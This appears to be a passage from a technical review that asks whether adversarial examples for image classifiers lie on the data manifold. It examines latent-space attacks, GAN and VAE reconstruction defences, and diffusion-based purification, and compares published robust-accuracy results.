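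The results for an adversarially trained network are unclear. With attacks restricted to 1,000 directions, its accuracy was 58.74% for one set of directions and 66.43% for the other. In the text, the lower figure is for the low-variance directions, but according to its heading, on-manifold attacks did more damage. Both figures are also below the 73.22% accuracy under an unrestricted attack, which should do at least as much damage as a restricted attack of the same size because it can use all the same perturbations.

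Xiao and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why pixel and latent attacks differ. Suppose the images of a class follow a bell curve with variance λ in each direction, and an attacker tries to make an image as improbable as possible for its class. If the image is a distance v from the class average in some direction, the attacker moves it further by

v / (Lλ − 1) when working in pixel space, and v / (L − 1) when working in latent space

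where L is a penalty on the perturbation's size and can differ between the attacks. Take two directions with variances of 1 and 0.01, in which images typically lie 1 and 0.1 from the average. With L = 200, the pixel attacker moves the image by 0.005 in the high-variance direction and 0.1 in the low-variance one. The latent attacker moves it ten times as far in the high-variance direction, whatever the value of L.

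The team found a similar pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the generator attacks moved images mainly along high-variance directions. They conclude that ordinary adversarial training concentrates on low-variance directions and misses on-manifold examples.

However, the attacker in this model tries to lower an image's probability, not to get it misclassified. The pixel attacker prefers low-variance directions because moving along them is the quickest way to make an image improbable, while the latent attacker prefers high-variance directions because the decoder stretches them. The model therefore explains how the choice of coordinates affects an attack's direction, but it doesn't show where a real classifier makes errors.

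### Similar latent codes

Some researchers infer that adversarial images are on the manifold because their latent codes resemble those of clean images. Dia and colleagues train a VAE with two encoders, one for clean codes and one for perturbed codes that must stay close to them. To test whether this preserves the manifold, they use 1,600 points in four classes from a Swiss roll, a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions. The codes of their adversarial examples have the same shape as the clean codes, whereas those of PGD examples stray from it.

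Two images can have similar codes, or similar CLIP embeddings, even if one is on the manifold and the other is off it. In the earlier example with three numbers (a, b, c), a cat has a = 1 and b = 0.1. If an encoder uses only a and c, it gives the altered cat (1, −0.1, c) the same code as the original. The altered cat is off the manifold and fools any classifier that relies on b.

Comparing the distributions of codes is even less informative, especially one coordinate at a time. Suppose the clean codes are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the adversarial codes are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the two codes in each set are equally common. Each coordinate has the same distribution in both sets, but no adversarial code matches a clean one. Even if the full distributions matched perfectly, the images might not have kept their labels. If an attack swapped the codes of the 3s and 8s, the overall distribution could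 stay the same, but each of those images would now show the other digit.

Dia and colleagues also train their model to keep the codes close, so the overlap partly shows that training worked. On the Swiss roll, they could have tested the claim directly by calculating how far each adversarial point is from the sheet, whose shape is known.

### Decoding from a diffusion model's latent space

Recent attacks often use Stable Diffusion, which generates latent codes with a diffusion model and turns them into images with a VAE decoder. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) encode a photograph with this VAE, change the code to raise a classifier's error, and decode the result. They penalise changes of more than 16/255 to any pixel value. They argue that the decoder restricts perturbations to smooth directions "aligned with the image manifold".

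For a 256 × 256 photograph, the code has 4,096 values. The decoder accepts any combination of them, so its range can have up to 4,096 dimensions, while estimates for ImageNet photographs are a few dozen. Stable Diffusion needs its diffusion model to choose codes that decode into natural images, because random codes generally don't. Shaar and colleagues' attack uses only the VAE. They also smooth the change to the code every ten steps because the search otherwise builds up local artifacts, which suggests that the search can produce unnatural images.

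Their evidence is that the perturbations are mostly low-frequency, meaning that they vary gradually across the image. But a faint colour gradient across a cat and its background, unrelated to the edges in the image, is also smooth, and a camera may never have produced it. The perturbations do transfer well. Those made on a ResNet-50 fooled a vision transformer on 71.3% of images, compared with 49.5% for the best competing method. This suggests that they exploit features that the networks share, but the example with three numbers shows that off-manifold perturbations can do this too.

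In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) do use the diffusion model. They add noise to an X-ray's code, have Stable Diffusion estimate the clean code in a single step, and decode the estimate. They train only the text prompt's numerical representation, until the decoded X-ray changes a classifier's diagnosis. They write that this method "ensures that perturbations remain on the diffusion manifold".

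The method ensures only that the image is an output of this procedure. A single-step estimate is roughly an average of all the clean codes that could have produced the noisy one, and the average of several plausible X-rays may not be plausible itself. The trained prompt can also differ from anything that real text would produce, so the diffusion model may receive inputs unlike those it was trained on.

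The correct label can change as well. Clinicians' interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the adversarial X-rays when the task was to detect one disease, but for only 73.8% when it covered many diseases. For the other 26.2%, the classifier's new prediction may have been correct. Some of the changes in interpretation may come from ordinary disagreement between readings, or from passing the X-ray through Stable Diffusion. Having clinicians read X-rays reconstructed with an untrained prompt would show how much of the 26.2% is due to the attack.

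## Reconstructing adversarial images with autoencoders and GANs

To test whether ordinary adversarial examples lie in a generator's range, we can take one, x′ = x + δ, and look for the latent code whose output comes closest to it:

z* = argmin ‖G(z) − x′‖²

We then measure the pixel error ‖G(z*) − x′‖ and check whether the classifier still gives the wrong label to the reconstruction G(z*). Stutz and colleagues measured the distance this way on FONTS, where they had the true decoder. For photographs, both results depend on how well the generator approximates the manifold.

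### Four possible outcomes

Whether a pixel error counts as small or large depends on the length of δ.

| Pixel error | Label of the reconstruction | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well below ‖δ‖ | Still wrong | The generator reproduced most of δ, so x′ lies in or near its range. |
| Well below ‖δ‖ | Correct again | The generator lost the small part of δ that mattered, or x′ was only just across the decision boundary. |
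| About ‖δ‖ or more | Correct again | The generator left out δ, perhaps along with natural detail. |
| About ‖δ‖ or more | Still wrong | The generator kept the part of δ that fools the classifier, or its output is so poor that the classifier would also get a reconstruction of the clean image wrong. |

A large pixel error in reconstructing x′ may come from the search rather than from where x′ lies. Suppose the search for the clean image x ended at an output G(z₀) with an error of e. By the triangle inequality, G(z₀) is at most e + ‖δ‖ from x′. If the reconstruction of x′ has a larger error than this, the search failed to find an output at least as close as G(z₀), and the excess error comes from the search.

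### A generator that can copy noise

How much noise a generator copies depends on the length of its code. Take a linear generator whose range is a flat k-dimensional space that contains the clean image x. The closest output to x + δ is x plus the component of δ that runs along the range. If δ is random noise of length 1.08 in 3072 dimensions, the error that remains is about

1.08 × √(1 − k/3072)

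| Code length k | Pixel error | Length of the part of δ that the generator reproduces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 1.07 | 0.11 |
| 1,536 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 3,072 | 0 | 1.08 |

With 3,072 code values, the generator copies the noise perfectly. It would copy an adversarial perturbation just as well.

The wrong label can survive reconstruction for the same reason. Suppose the classifier's score is linear and δ follows its gradient, whose direction is unrelated to the generator's range. The reconstruction then keeps a fraction k/3072 of the change in the score, which is 1%, 50% or 100% for the three generators in the table. With 1,536 code values, the wrong label survives if the attacker moved the score more than twice as far as needed to reach the decision boundary.

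### Controls

To interpret a reconstruction, we need to know how the same generator handles other inputs:

- **Random noise as long as δ, added to the same image.** If the generator reproduces this too, its success with δ tells us nothing about the manifold.
- **Clean images that it didn't see in training.** These show how much natural detail it loses.
- **Unrelated images**, such as house numbers for a generator trained on animals and vehicles. If it reproduces them well, its range is much wider than the manifold it is supposed to represent.
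- **Its own outputs.** They lie in its range by construction, so any error on them comes from the search.

Repeating the test with several code lengths also helps. The most informative result would be a code length at which the generator reproduces δ but not the noise of equal norm.

The pixel error also has to be compared with the length of δ, because for colour photographs the error is often far larger. In Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the autoencoder's error was 7.88 and a typical perturbation had length 0.30. Even if the perturbation were entirely perpendicular to the autoencoder's range, it would raise the error only to √(7.88² + 0.30²) ≈ 7.89.

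A researcher who has both the clean and the adversarial image can get around this by reconstructing both and measuring how much of δ appears in the difference:

retained share = (G(z*) − G(z₀)) · δ / ‖δ‖²

Natural detail missing from both reconstructions cancels out. For a linear generator, the result is exactly the fraction of δ's squared length that lies in the generator's range. This fraction averages k/D when δ is random noise.

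The same test would also work on the autoencoder in Stable Diffusion, which encodes the 196,608 values of a 256 × 256 photograph as 4,096. A linear generator with the same code length would retain 4,096/196,608, or about 2%, of random noise. If the autoencoder retained far more of an adversarial perturbation, this would suggest that the perturbation resembles natural detail.

The experiments below mostly compare adversarial images with clean ones. They show whether reconstruction corrects the classifier's prediction, but without a noise control they can't show that a generator treats adversarial perturbations differently from noise.

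### Defense-GAN

In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) expected clean images to lie close to a GAN's range and adversarial images to lie farther away. Their defence gives the classifier the GAN's reconstruction of an image, which it usually finds by taking 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starting codes.

On MNIST, the single-step attack reduced one undefended classifier's accuracy from 99.7% to 21.7%. With Defense-GAN, the same classifier scored 98.8% under the attack. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.3, so a perturbation could have a length of up to 8.4, far longer than an attacker needs on these digits.

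Samangouei and colleagues also tested MagNet, an earlier defence that passes each image through an autoencoder. In these tests, the attacker couldn't see inside the classifier and made the perturbations on a substitute network. Across eight pairs of classifier and substitute, accuracy on MNIST was 88–94% with Defense-GAN and 46–76% with MagNet. Attacks survived reconstruction much more often with MagNet, so whether the adversarial label survives depends on the generative model as well as the image.

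Running the search for more gradient steps raised accuracy on clean images, but beyond a certain number of steps it lowered accuracy on adversarial ones. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a long search retains some of the adversarial noise. The generator's range must therefore contain outputs that reproduce part of δ, and the defence worked partly because the search stopped before reaching them.

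Some of the attacks also seem to have been weak, since attackers with full knowledge of the classifier and the defence did worse than those who used a substitute network. For the same classifier, accuracy was 98.8% against the informed attacker and 91–93% against the others. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 87.9% and 48–59%. Extra knowledge shouldn't make an attacker weaker, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists this pattern as a sign that a defence has made the gradients useless to the attacker.

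### Adversarial examples in the GAN's range

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner first considered an ideal Defense-GAN that always finds the GAN output closest to its input. They searched the GAN's range for images that were close to an MNIST test digit but that the classifier got wrong. The search always succeeded, and the images it found were at an average distance of about 2.1 from the original digit, compared with 1.45 for ordinary adversarial examples. An ideal Defense-GAN would return these images unchanged, so the classifier would still get them wrong.

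Staying in the GAN's range made the perturbations only about 1.5 times as long, compared with 3.6 times for Shamir and colleagues' tangent-only attacks on MNIST. The difference may be partly due to the experiments' different models and attacks, but a curved range can also contain nearby images that its tangent space misses. The distance of 2.1 includes the gap between the test digit and the GAN's best copy of it, so the change within the range may be smaller. However, a change of this size can be visible on a digit, and some of the images may have become ambiguous.

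The real Defense-GAN often classified these images correctly. Its generator could produce them exactly, but its search ended at other outputs. A corrected label is therefore not evidence that an image was outside the generator's range. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced the accuracy to 55%, but they needed a different attack that accounted for the imperfect search.

### Colour images and InvGAN

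In *Invert and Defend*, Lin, Samangouei and colleagues (2019) made the search faster and more reliable with InvGAN, which uses an encoder to estimate the starting code. They trained the encoder on the GAN's own outputs, whose codes they knew, and then refined its estimate with gradient steps.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, a direct search without the encoder produced a mean squared error of 0.03, and a classifier labelled 44% of the reconstructions correctly. InvGAN had a higher error, 0.08, but the classifier labelled 59% of its reconstructions correctly. Reconstructions can therefore be closer to the originals in pixel values but harder to classify.

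They then attacked the classifiers and passed the resulting images through InvGAN. The CIFAR-10 GAN in this test had a more complex design. The single-step attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CelebA.

| Image set | Classifier alone, clean | Classifier alone, single-step | Classifier alone, Carlini–Wagner | With InvGAN, clean | With InvGAN, single-step | With InvGAN, Carlini–Wagner |
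| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99% | 18% | 1% | 99% | 78% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92% | 6% | 6% | 88% | 28% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 16% | 2% | 66% | 60% | 58% |
| CelebA | 97% | 5% | 4% | 93% | 90% | 92% |

After InvGAN reconstructed the CIFAR-10 images, the attacks reduced accuracy by only 6–8 percentage points. But reconstruction alone had already lowered accuracy on clean images by 29 points. The GAN lost much of the natural detail that the classifier needed, so losing a faint perturbation too isn't surprising.

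The CelebA results are more informative. The reconstructions kept enough detail for the classifier to get 93% of clean faces right, and they removed nearly all of the attacks' effect. We would expect this if the perturbations pointed out of the GAN's range, but reconstruction would probably also remove random noise of the same length.

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, reconstruction undid Carlini and Wagner's attack almost completely but was much less effective against the single-step attack. The single-step attack used its full allowance of 0.3 rather than the smallest change that works, and a larger change is more likely to survive reconstruction, as in the linear example. Some of the Fashion-MNIST failures may not be due to the GAN, since Samangouei and colleagues found that people also struggle to recognise the clothes at this noise level.

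The team also attacked InvGAN and the classifier together. On MNIST, an attack on the classifier alone mostly changed the background, but an attack on the combined system had to "erase" strokes. This fits the idea that a GAN trained on digits reproduces changes to a digit's shape but not a pattern of grey specks. Erasing a stroke can also turn an 8 into a 3, which makes the successful attacks harder to count as adversarial examples.

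On CIFAR-10, the attack on the whole system produced obvious noise, and Lin, Samangouei and colleagues conclude that InvGAN is difficult to fool with small perturbations. But attacks of this type usually compute the gradient as if the reconstruction were identical to the input. That approximation is poor for a GAN that changes the classifier's answer on about a third of clean images, so a better attack might have found smaller perturbations.

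### Estimating the image and the perturbation together

Finding the closest output removes only the component of δ that is normal to the range. Suppose all clean images lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, and an attacker moves the image (1, 0) by δ = (1, 1) to (2, 1). The closest point on the axis is (2, 0), so the tangent component of δ remains. If we also know that this attacker always moves images along the direction (1, 1), we can recover the clean image, because (1, 0) is the only point on the axis from which that direction leads to (2, 1).

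Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, apply this idea to GANs. They model an adversarial image as

x′ ≈ G(z) + Bc

where the columns of B are perturbations from attacks on training images, grouped by class and type of attack, and c says how much of each to use. The algorithm alternates between improving z and improving c. Besides the clean image, it aims to identify the type of attack.

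They prove that, under certain conditions, the error in z and c shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. The most important condition is that the gradient stays large whenever the estimates are far from the true values. This rules out cases where the algorithm reaches a different combination of z and c that fits the image equally well, because the gradient there would be zero. In the example, such cases would arise if the attacker moved images along the horizontal axis, since (2, 0) could then be a clean image or any other point on the axis plus a perturbation. Thaker and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds in practice and show that it follows from earlier work's assumptions about networks with random weights.

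B typically has more columns than an image has pixel values, so it can reproduce any image without the GAN if the columns point in enough different directions. Thaker and colleagues therefore add a penalty that favours solutions with only a few groups of columns. They prove that the algorithm with this penalty reaches the lowest possible value of its objective, but not that the resulting G(z) is the clean image.

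The method could correct adversarial examples that simple reconstruction doesn't, including some whose perturbations run partly along the GAN's range. We can't use it to measure how many perturbations do so, because it assumes that clean images lie in that range and that B can describe the attack.

### VAEs with too many dimensions

A generative model can also fail to remove a perturbation because training gave it the wrong manifold. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks*, study this with artificial data. A VAE treats each data point as a decoded latent code plus random noise:

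x = f(z) + noise

A VAE can remove a perturbation only if it models it as noise. If the VAE has more latent dimensions than the manifold has dimensions and underestimates the noise, it encodes the noise in the spare dimensions. In an illustration by Yacoby and colleagues, such a VAE barely moves a grid of points. It also barely moves an adversarial example, so the classifier still gets it wrong, even though the perturbation took it off the true manifold.

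The usual way of choosing the code length can cause this problem. A VAE's training objective rewards both a good fit to the data and latent codes that the encoder can describe with a simple bell curve. If the data lie along a figure of eight and the code has a single latent value, a noisy point near the crossing could have come from two very different codes. One bell curve describes that situation badly, but extra latent values remove the ambiguity.

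Yacoby and colleagues placed a figure of eight in a five-dimensional space and compared VAEs with different code lengths. The correct code length was one latent value, but the loss (lower is better) was −0.127 with one value, −0.260 with two and −0.234 with three. For data in clusters around a circle, the loss also fell with extra values, but only slightly, from 4.433 with one to 4.377 with three. A researcher who chose the code length by this loss could get a VAE that reproduces off-manifold perturbations and mistake this for evidence that the perturbations lie on the manifold.

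A VAE can also make the opposite error and overestimate the noise, in which case it may remove real variation along with the perturbation. On data arranged in a spiral, the same objective led to noise variance estimates of 0.014 and 0.020 when the true value was 0.01. Yacoby and colleagues demonstrate these failures on simple shapes, so we can't infer from their results how often VAEs trained on photographs have either problem.

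### Reconstruction error as a detector

If adversarial images lie farther from the generator's range than clean ones, they should have larger reconstruction errors. Samangouei and colleagues therefore flagged an image as adversarial if its squared pixel error exceeded a threshold. This worked well on MNIST for large perturbations, especially with many starting codes. They had difficulty detecting very small perturbations, which barely change the total error, without many false alarms.

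InvGAN instead compares the classifier's activations on the image with its activations on the reconstruction. This detected Carlini and Wagner's attack with an AUC of 98.8% on MNIST and 83.7% on CIFAR-10. As with the LID detector, differences in the classifier's activations don't show that adversarial images are far from the generator's range in pixel space.

*DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) uses the classifier's early layers as the detector's encoder and trains a decoder to reconstruct the image from their activations. A perturbation that disturbs these activations should also spoil the reconstruction, so the system rejects images with unusual reconstruction errors. It classifies the reconstructions of the remaining images to try to remove weaker perturbations.

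Liu and colleagues included a noise control, but only for the activations. On 1,000 MNIST digits, Gaussian noise moved the activations by 36 on average, while single-step and PGD perturbations of the same nominal strength moved them by 103 and 96. The classifier's layers amplify adversarial perturbations more than noise, but this is expected of any perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, whether the resulting image is on or off the manifold.

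Liu and colleagues report that the reconstruction errors of clean and adversarial images overlapped, so no fixed threshold separates them perfectly, especially when the attack is weak. The overlap was greater on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. They improved the separation by training a second autoencoder on the pattern of errors in clean images. They then detected every adversarial example made with a single-step attack on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they detected all such examples at most attack strengths, but missed some of the weakest and falsely flagged 3.5% of clean images. They mainly considered attackers who knew the classifier but not that a detector was in place, so these results provide little evidence of how well the method detects adaptive attacks.

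### Attacks on the autoencoder itself

An attacker can also target the encoder. In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) looked for a small change to an image that would give it nearly the same latent code as a different target image, so that an autoencoder would reconstruct the target instead, for example by turning one digit into another. Attempts to control the output directly only made it blurry.

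They tested 25 pairs of images from MNIST and 25 from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and varied how strongly they penalised large changes. Changes about as small as those that fool classifiers left the reconstructions almost unchanged. With larger changes, the reconstruction moved closer to the target, roughly in proportion to the size of the change, until it matched the target about as well as the autoencoder allowed. VAEs were slightly more resistant than ordinary autoencoders, and the MNIST models were much more resistant than the SVHN models.

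Tabacof and colleagues found that a classifier's raw score, like an autoencoder's output, changes roughly in proportion to the perturbation. The sudden jump from one label to another appears when the classifier converts its scores into probabilities. An autoencoder has no such final step, so a small change in its code produces only a small change in its output.

These autoencoders had short codes, with 20 values for MNIST and 100 for SVHN. A linear generator with the same code lengths would retain only about 3% of random noise, so the autoencoders would probably leave out most small perturbations, adversarial or not. Larger attacks on the encoder, however, can make it produce a code for the wrong image even though a much closer reconstruction exists. Continuing the search from the clean image's code would reveal that closer reconstruction.

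## Removing perturbations with diffusion models

The GANs in the reconstruction experiments removed much of the detail in colour photographs along with the perturbations. A diffusion model doesn't compress an image into a short code, so it can remove noise and still keep most of the picture. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used this idea to build a purifier called DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. They compared it with other generative models as a defence for a classifier that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces, using attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 16/255. Accuracy under attack was 90.63% with DiffPure, 75.00% with the best GAN and 0% with a VAE.

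### Adding noise and taking it away

DiffPure works in three steps.

1. Mix the image x′, which may be adversarial, with random noise ε:

   x(t*) = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · ε

2. Run the diffusion model's reverse process from x(t*). It removes the noise in many small steps, each of which also adds a little fresh noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The time t* runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (pure noise), and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly used t* = 0.1, which makes α about 0.90 with the usual noise schedule. The noise then changes a typical pixel value by about 41 of the 255 brightness steps, while the attacker can change it by at most 8.

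Nie and colleagues give a two-part argument for why this should work. They prove that adding noise brings the distribution p of clean images and the distribution q of adversarial images closer together, as measured by the KL divergence:

∂/∂t D_KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ) ≤ 0

The reverse process removes the noise added to clean images. If the distributions of clean and adversarial images are close enough after noise is added, it should also turn the noisy adversarial images into clean ones. Too much noise would erase the object along with the perturbation, so t*, which sets the amount of noise, has to be a compromise. In tests, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as t* increased, while robust accuracy rose and then fell.

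The first part of the argument is true of any two distributions, such as photographs of cats and of dogs, and it doesn't show how close they get. At t* = 0.1 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 9, but it is spread over 3072 directions, so its typical size along any one of them is 0.16. An adversarial perturbation δ of length 1.08 lies entirely along one direction, where it is about six times as large as the noise. Someone who knew the clean image and the direction of δ could still easily tell whether the noisy image was adversarial. The noise therefore doesn't hide δ, and most of the removal has to happen in the reverse process.

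The second part of the argument comes with a bound on the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C + γS

Here γ grows with t*, C is at least √(2D), and S depends on how large the model's score can get. The last two terms are never negative, so the bound is never smaller than ‖δ‖. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, the middle term alone is about 13, twelve times the length of a typical perturbation. The bound therefore allows the purified image to be much farther from the original than the adversarial image.

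### From 71% to 46%

On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 8/255, Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy and 89.02% clean accuracy. The best network of the same design that was adversarially trained without extra data had 65.24% robust accuracy. They used AutoAttack on 512 test images and averaged its gradients over 20 random runs of the purifier.

"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" reports a result that is hard to explain if DiffPure works by returning images to the manifold. When the same diffusion model was run without fresh noise in the reverse process, clean accuracy rose slightly, to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell to 39.86%. The paper suggests that the deterministic version is easier to attack.

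An adaptive attack needs the gradient of the whole system. The reverse process passes the image through a large network about a hundred times, so storing every intermediate result takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. The result is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

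Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed the gradient through a shorter reverse process that removes the same total noise in fewer steps. This gradient is approximate, but it made the attack much stronger. Under PGD, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with the approximate ones. AutoAttack, the standard test for adversarially trained networks, reduced accuracy only to 63.60%. A related diffusion purifier kept 75.59% accuracy under BPDA, an older attack that replaces the purifier with an approximation when computing the gradient. Its accuracy was only 24.06% under PGD with gradients through a shorter reverse process.

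Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, computed the full gradient by storing some intermediate results and recalculating the rest. With 200 PGD steps and 20 purifier runs per step, they measured 45.83% on 512 images. Doubling the runs gave 45.64%, and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, both within the margin of error. Two teams using different gradients got similar results, and more computation did not improve the attack, which suggests that about 46% is close to the limit for this type of attack.

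### Attackers who know the noise

In the attacks so far, the attacker has to choose δ before the purifier draws its random noise, and the best δ for one draw may be nearly useless for another. Attackers usually address this by averaging the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of existing attacks against diffusion purifiers to this randomness, memory use, and vanishing or exploding gradients, and proposes an attack to address all three.

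Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured how much averaging helps. They found the best perturbation for one draw of noise and compared others with it by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The best perturbation for a different draw had an average similarity of 0.08, and the averaged attack reached only 0.17. When they made perturbations for one draw and tested them on another, accuracy stayed at 77.4%.

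Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, tested attackers who knew some or all of the random numbers the purifier would use. They compared two versions of the reverse process. DDPM adds fresh noise at each step, whereas DDIM adds none, so its only randomness is the noise mixed in at the start. When the attacker knew only that initial noise, the DDIM purifier lost almost all its robustness, while the DDPM purifier kept much of it. The DDPM purifier's robustness collapsed only when the attacker also knew the noise added at each step. According to Liu and Wei, robust accuracy in this setting was 16.8%.

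Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion purifiers evade attacks mainly through randomness, not by removing perturbations. They present this as a challenge to the idea that added noise washes δ out. But the theorem of Nie and colleagues applies to noise that nobody knows in advance. Once the attacker knows the noise, adding it only shifts every image by the same amount, so x and x + δ stay almost exactly as far apart as before. The experiment is therefore consistent with the theorem, and tests how much of the defence remains when the theorem no longer applies.

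Liu and Wei ran a similar test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a DDPM purifier and 40 PGD steps. Robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% when the noise was fixed and known to the attacker. They attribute the difference to randomness, which makes it harder for the attacker to find the right direction. The drop slightly overstates this effect, because the attack behind the 71.9% used one noise draw at a time, and averaging over 15 draws alone lowered accuracy to 59.3%.

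| Test of a diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10, L∞ limit 8/255 | Does the attacker know the noise? | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | No | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD, approximate gradients | No | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues, PGD, full gradients | No | 45.83% |
| Liu and Wei, PGD, full gradients | Yes | 23.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, as quoted by Liu and Wei | Yes | 16.8% |

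The first three rows show progress in attacking the same defence. The last two measure something different, since a real purifier can draw new noise for every image and keep it secret. About 46% is the more relevant figure for someone protecting a classifier, if the attacker gets only one try. If a perturbation fools the purifier on 30% of draws, an attacker who submits the same image ten times has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of succeeding at least once.

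The results with known noise are more useful for the question of geometry. Fixing the noise makes the purifier a deterministic function from images to images, so we can ask which perturbations it removes.

### Where robust accuracy stands

Purification with a diffusion model makes adversarial examples nearly harmless if the attacker did not account for it. Li and colleagues made adversarial examples against an undefended classifier of house numbers and then passed them through DiffPure. The classifier labeled 91.49% of the purified images correctly, compared with 93.93% of clean images.

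Several teams have tried to close the gap for adaptive attacks. Li and colleagues built a purifier, ADBM, by retraining the diffusion model on adversarial images so that its reverse process leads from a noisy adversarial image to the clean original. They compared ADBM with DiffPure and with a network adversarially trained on about 50 million generated images, using the same classifier design for all three. The L1 size in the table is the sum of the absolute changes to pixel values.

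| Defence | Clean accuracy | L∞ limit 8/255 | L1 limit 12 | L2 limit 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training (L∞ attacks only) | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
| DiffPure, five reverse steps | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM, five reverse steps | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

The evaluation used AutoAttack on the adversarially trained network and PGD with averaged gradients on the purifiers, since the latter is the stronger attack on randomized defences. Adversarial training is much more robust than purification to the kind of attack it trained for, but much less robust to other kinds. Purification doesn't depend on the attack in this way, because a diffusion model learns only what images look like.

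Liu and colleagues also trained diffusion models on adversarial perturbations, after reshaping each perturbation to have the same distribution of values as random noise. Against a PGD attack with 200 steps and 20 random draws per step, this raised DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.93% to 55.76%. The training also helped when the attacker knew the noise, so the purifier had become better at removing perturbations and did not rely only on unpredictable noise. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, the same training raised robust accuracy only from 35.31% to 35.83%.

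Other work changes the noise. *Purify++* (2023) combines a better diffusion model with a setting that controls how random the reverse process is, and reports a significant gain from tuning that setting. *NADD* (2026) is also based on amplifying noise. Such gains are hard to interpret unless the test also holds the noise fixed, because extra randomness makes a purifier harder to attack even if it removes no more of δ. Thorough tests also take a lot of computing time. Liu and colleagues needed about seven days on eight graphics cards to attack 1,024 ImageNet-sized photographs.

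### Purified images are farther from the original

Nie and colleagues describe purification as recovering the clean image. Liu and Wei checked this by measuring how far CIFAR-10 images were from their clean originals before and after purification. They also measured structural similarity, which scores how alike two images look and equals 1 when they are identical.

| Purifier | L2 distance, before | L2 distance, after | Similarity, before | Similarity, after |
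| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDPM | 1.077 | 3.641 | 0.965 | 0.796 |
| DDPM without the initial noise | 1.149 | 3.078 | 0.965 | 0.837 |
| DDIM | 1.080 | 2.810 | 0.964 | 0.869 |

All three purifiers moved the images farther from the originals. On ImageNet, the distance grew from 3.5 to 17.7. Liu and Wei reject the view that purification works by pulling an adversarial image back towards the clean one.

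They also ran a control that most of the GAN experiments lacked, adding random noise to the same images. With noise of length 1.004, the images were 3.598 from the originals after DDPM purification, almost the same distance as with adversarial perturbations. Purification did bring images with longer noise closer to the originals, reducing the distance from 4.0 to 3.8 and from 16.1 to 9.3. The purifier evidently redraws the fine detail of any image, and this alone moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 3.6.

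Because purification redraws detail, the distance from the original image is a poor guide to how much of δ was removed. Suppose purification left a quarter of the perturbation's length, at right angles to the redrawn detail. The total distance would be √(3.60² + 0.25²) ≈ 3.61, almost the same as with no perturbation. An image can therefore end up three times as far from its original while losing most of δ. Purification produces a different picture of the same object rather than reversing the attacker's step.

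Liu and Wei also tested whether purifiers are robust because they make adversarial images, as a group, resemble clean ones. They measured the resemblance with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by their activations in a trained network. Purification brought the two sets closer. But when they ran the purifier without initial noise for 150 steps instead of 20, the FID worsened from 0.150 to 0.201, while robust accuracy with known noise rose from 3.5% to 43.0%.

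### How much of a perturbation survives

The redrawn detail cancels out if we purify the clean image and the perturbed one with the same noise and compare the results. Liu and Wei call the outcome the compression rate:

CR = ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

Here f is the purifier with its noise fixed, and η is a perturbation. A rate of 1 means the perturbation keeps its full length, and 0 means it vanishes. The rate is averaged over random perturbations as large as the attacker's limit.

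With its random noise fixed, a diffusion purifier shrank a cloud of perturbed images around a clean CIFAR-10 image from a radius of 1.004 to 0.241. When the noise varied, the cloud expanded to 3.282. The noise contributed about 170 times as much variance to the output as the perturbations did, which explains why attackers who can't see the noise have such trouble defeating the purifier.

A lower compression rate went with higher robust accuracy across all three purifiers.

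| Purifier and measurement | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDPM, compression rate | 0.552 | 0.299 | 0.231 | 0.201 |
| DDPM, robust accuracy | 0.1% | 8.6% | 23.7% | 35.3% |
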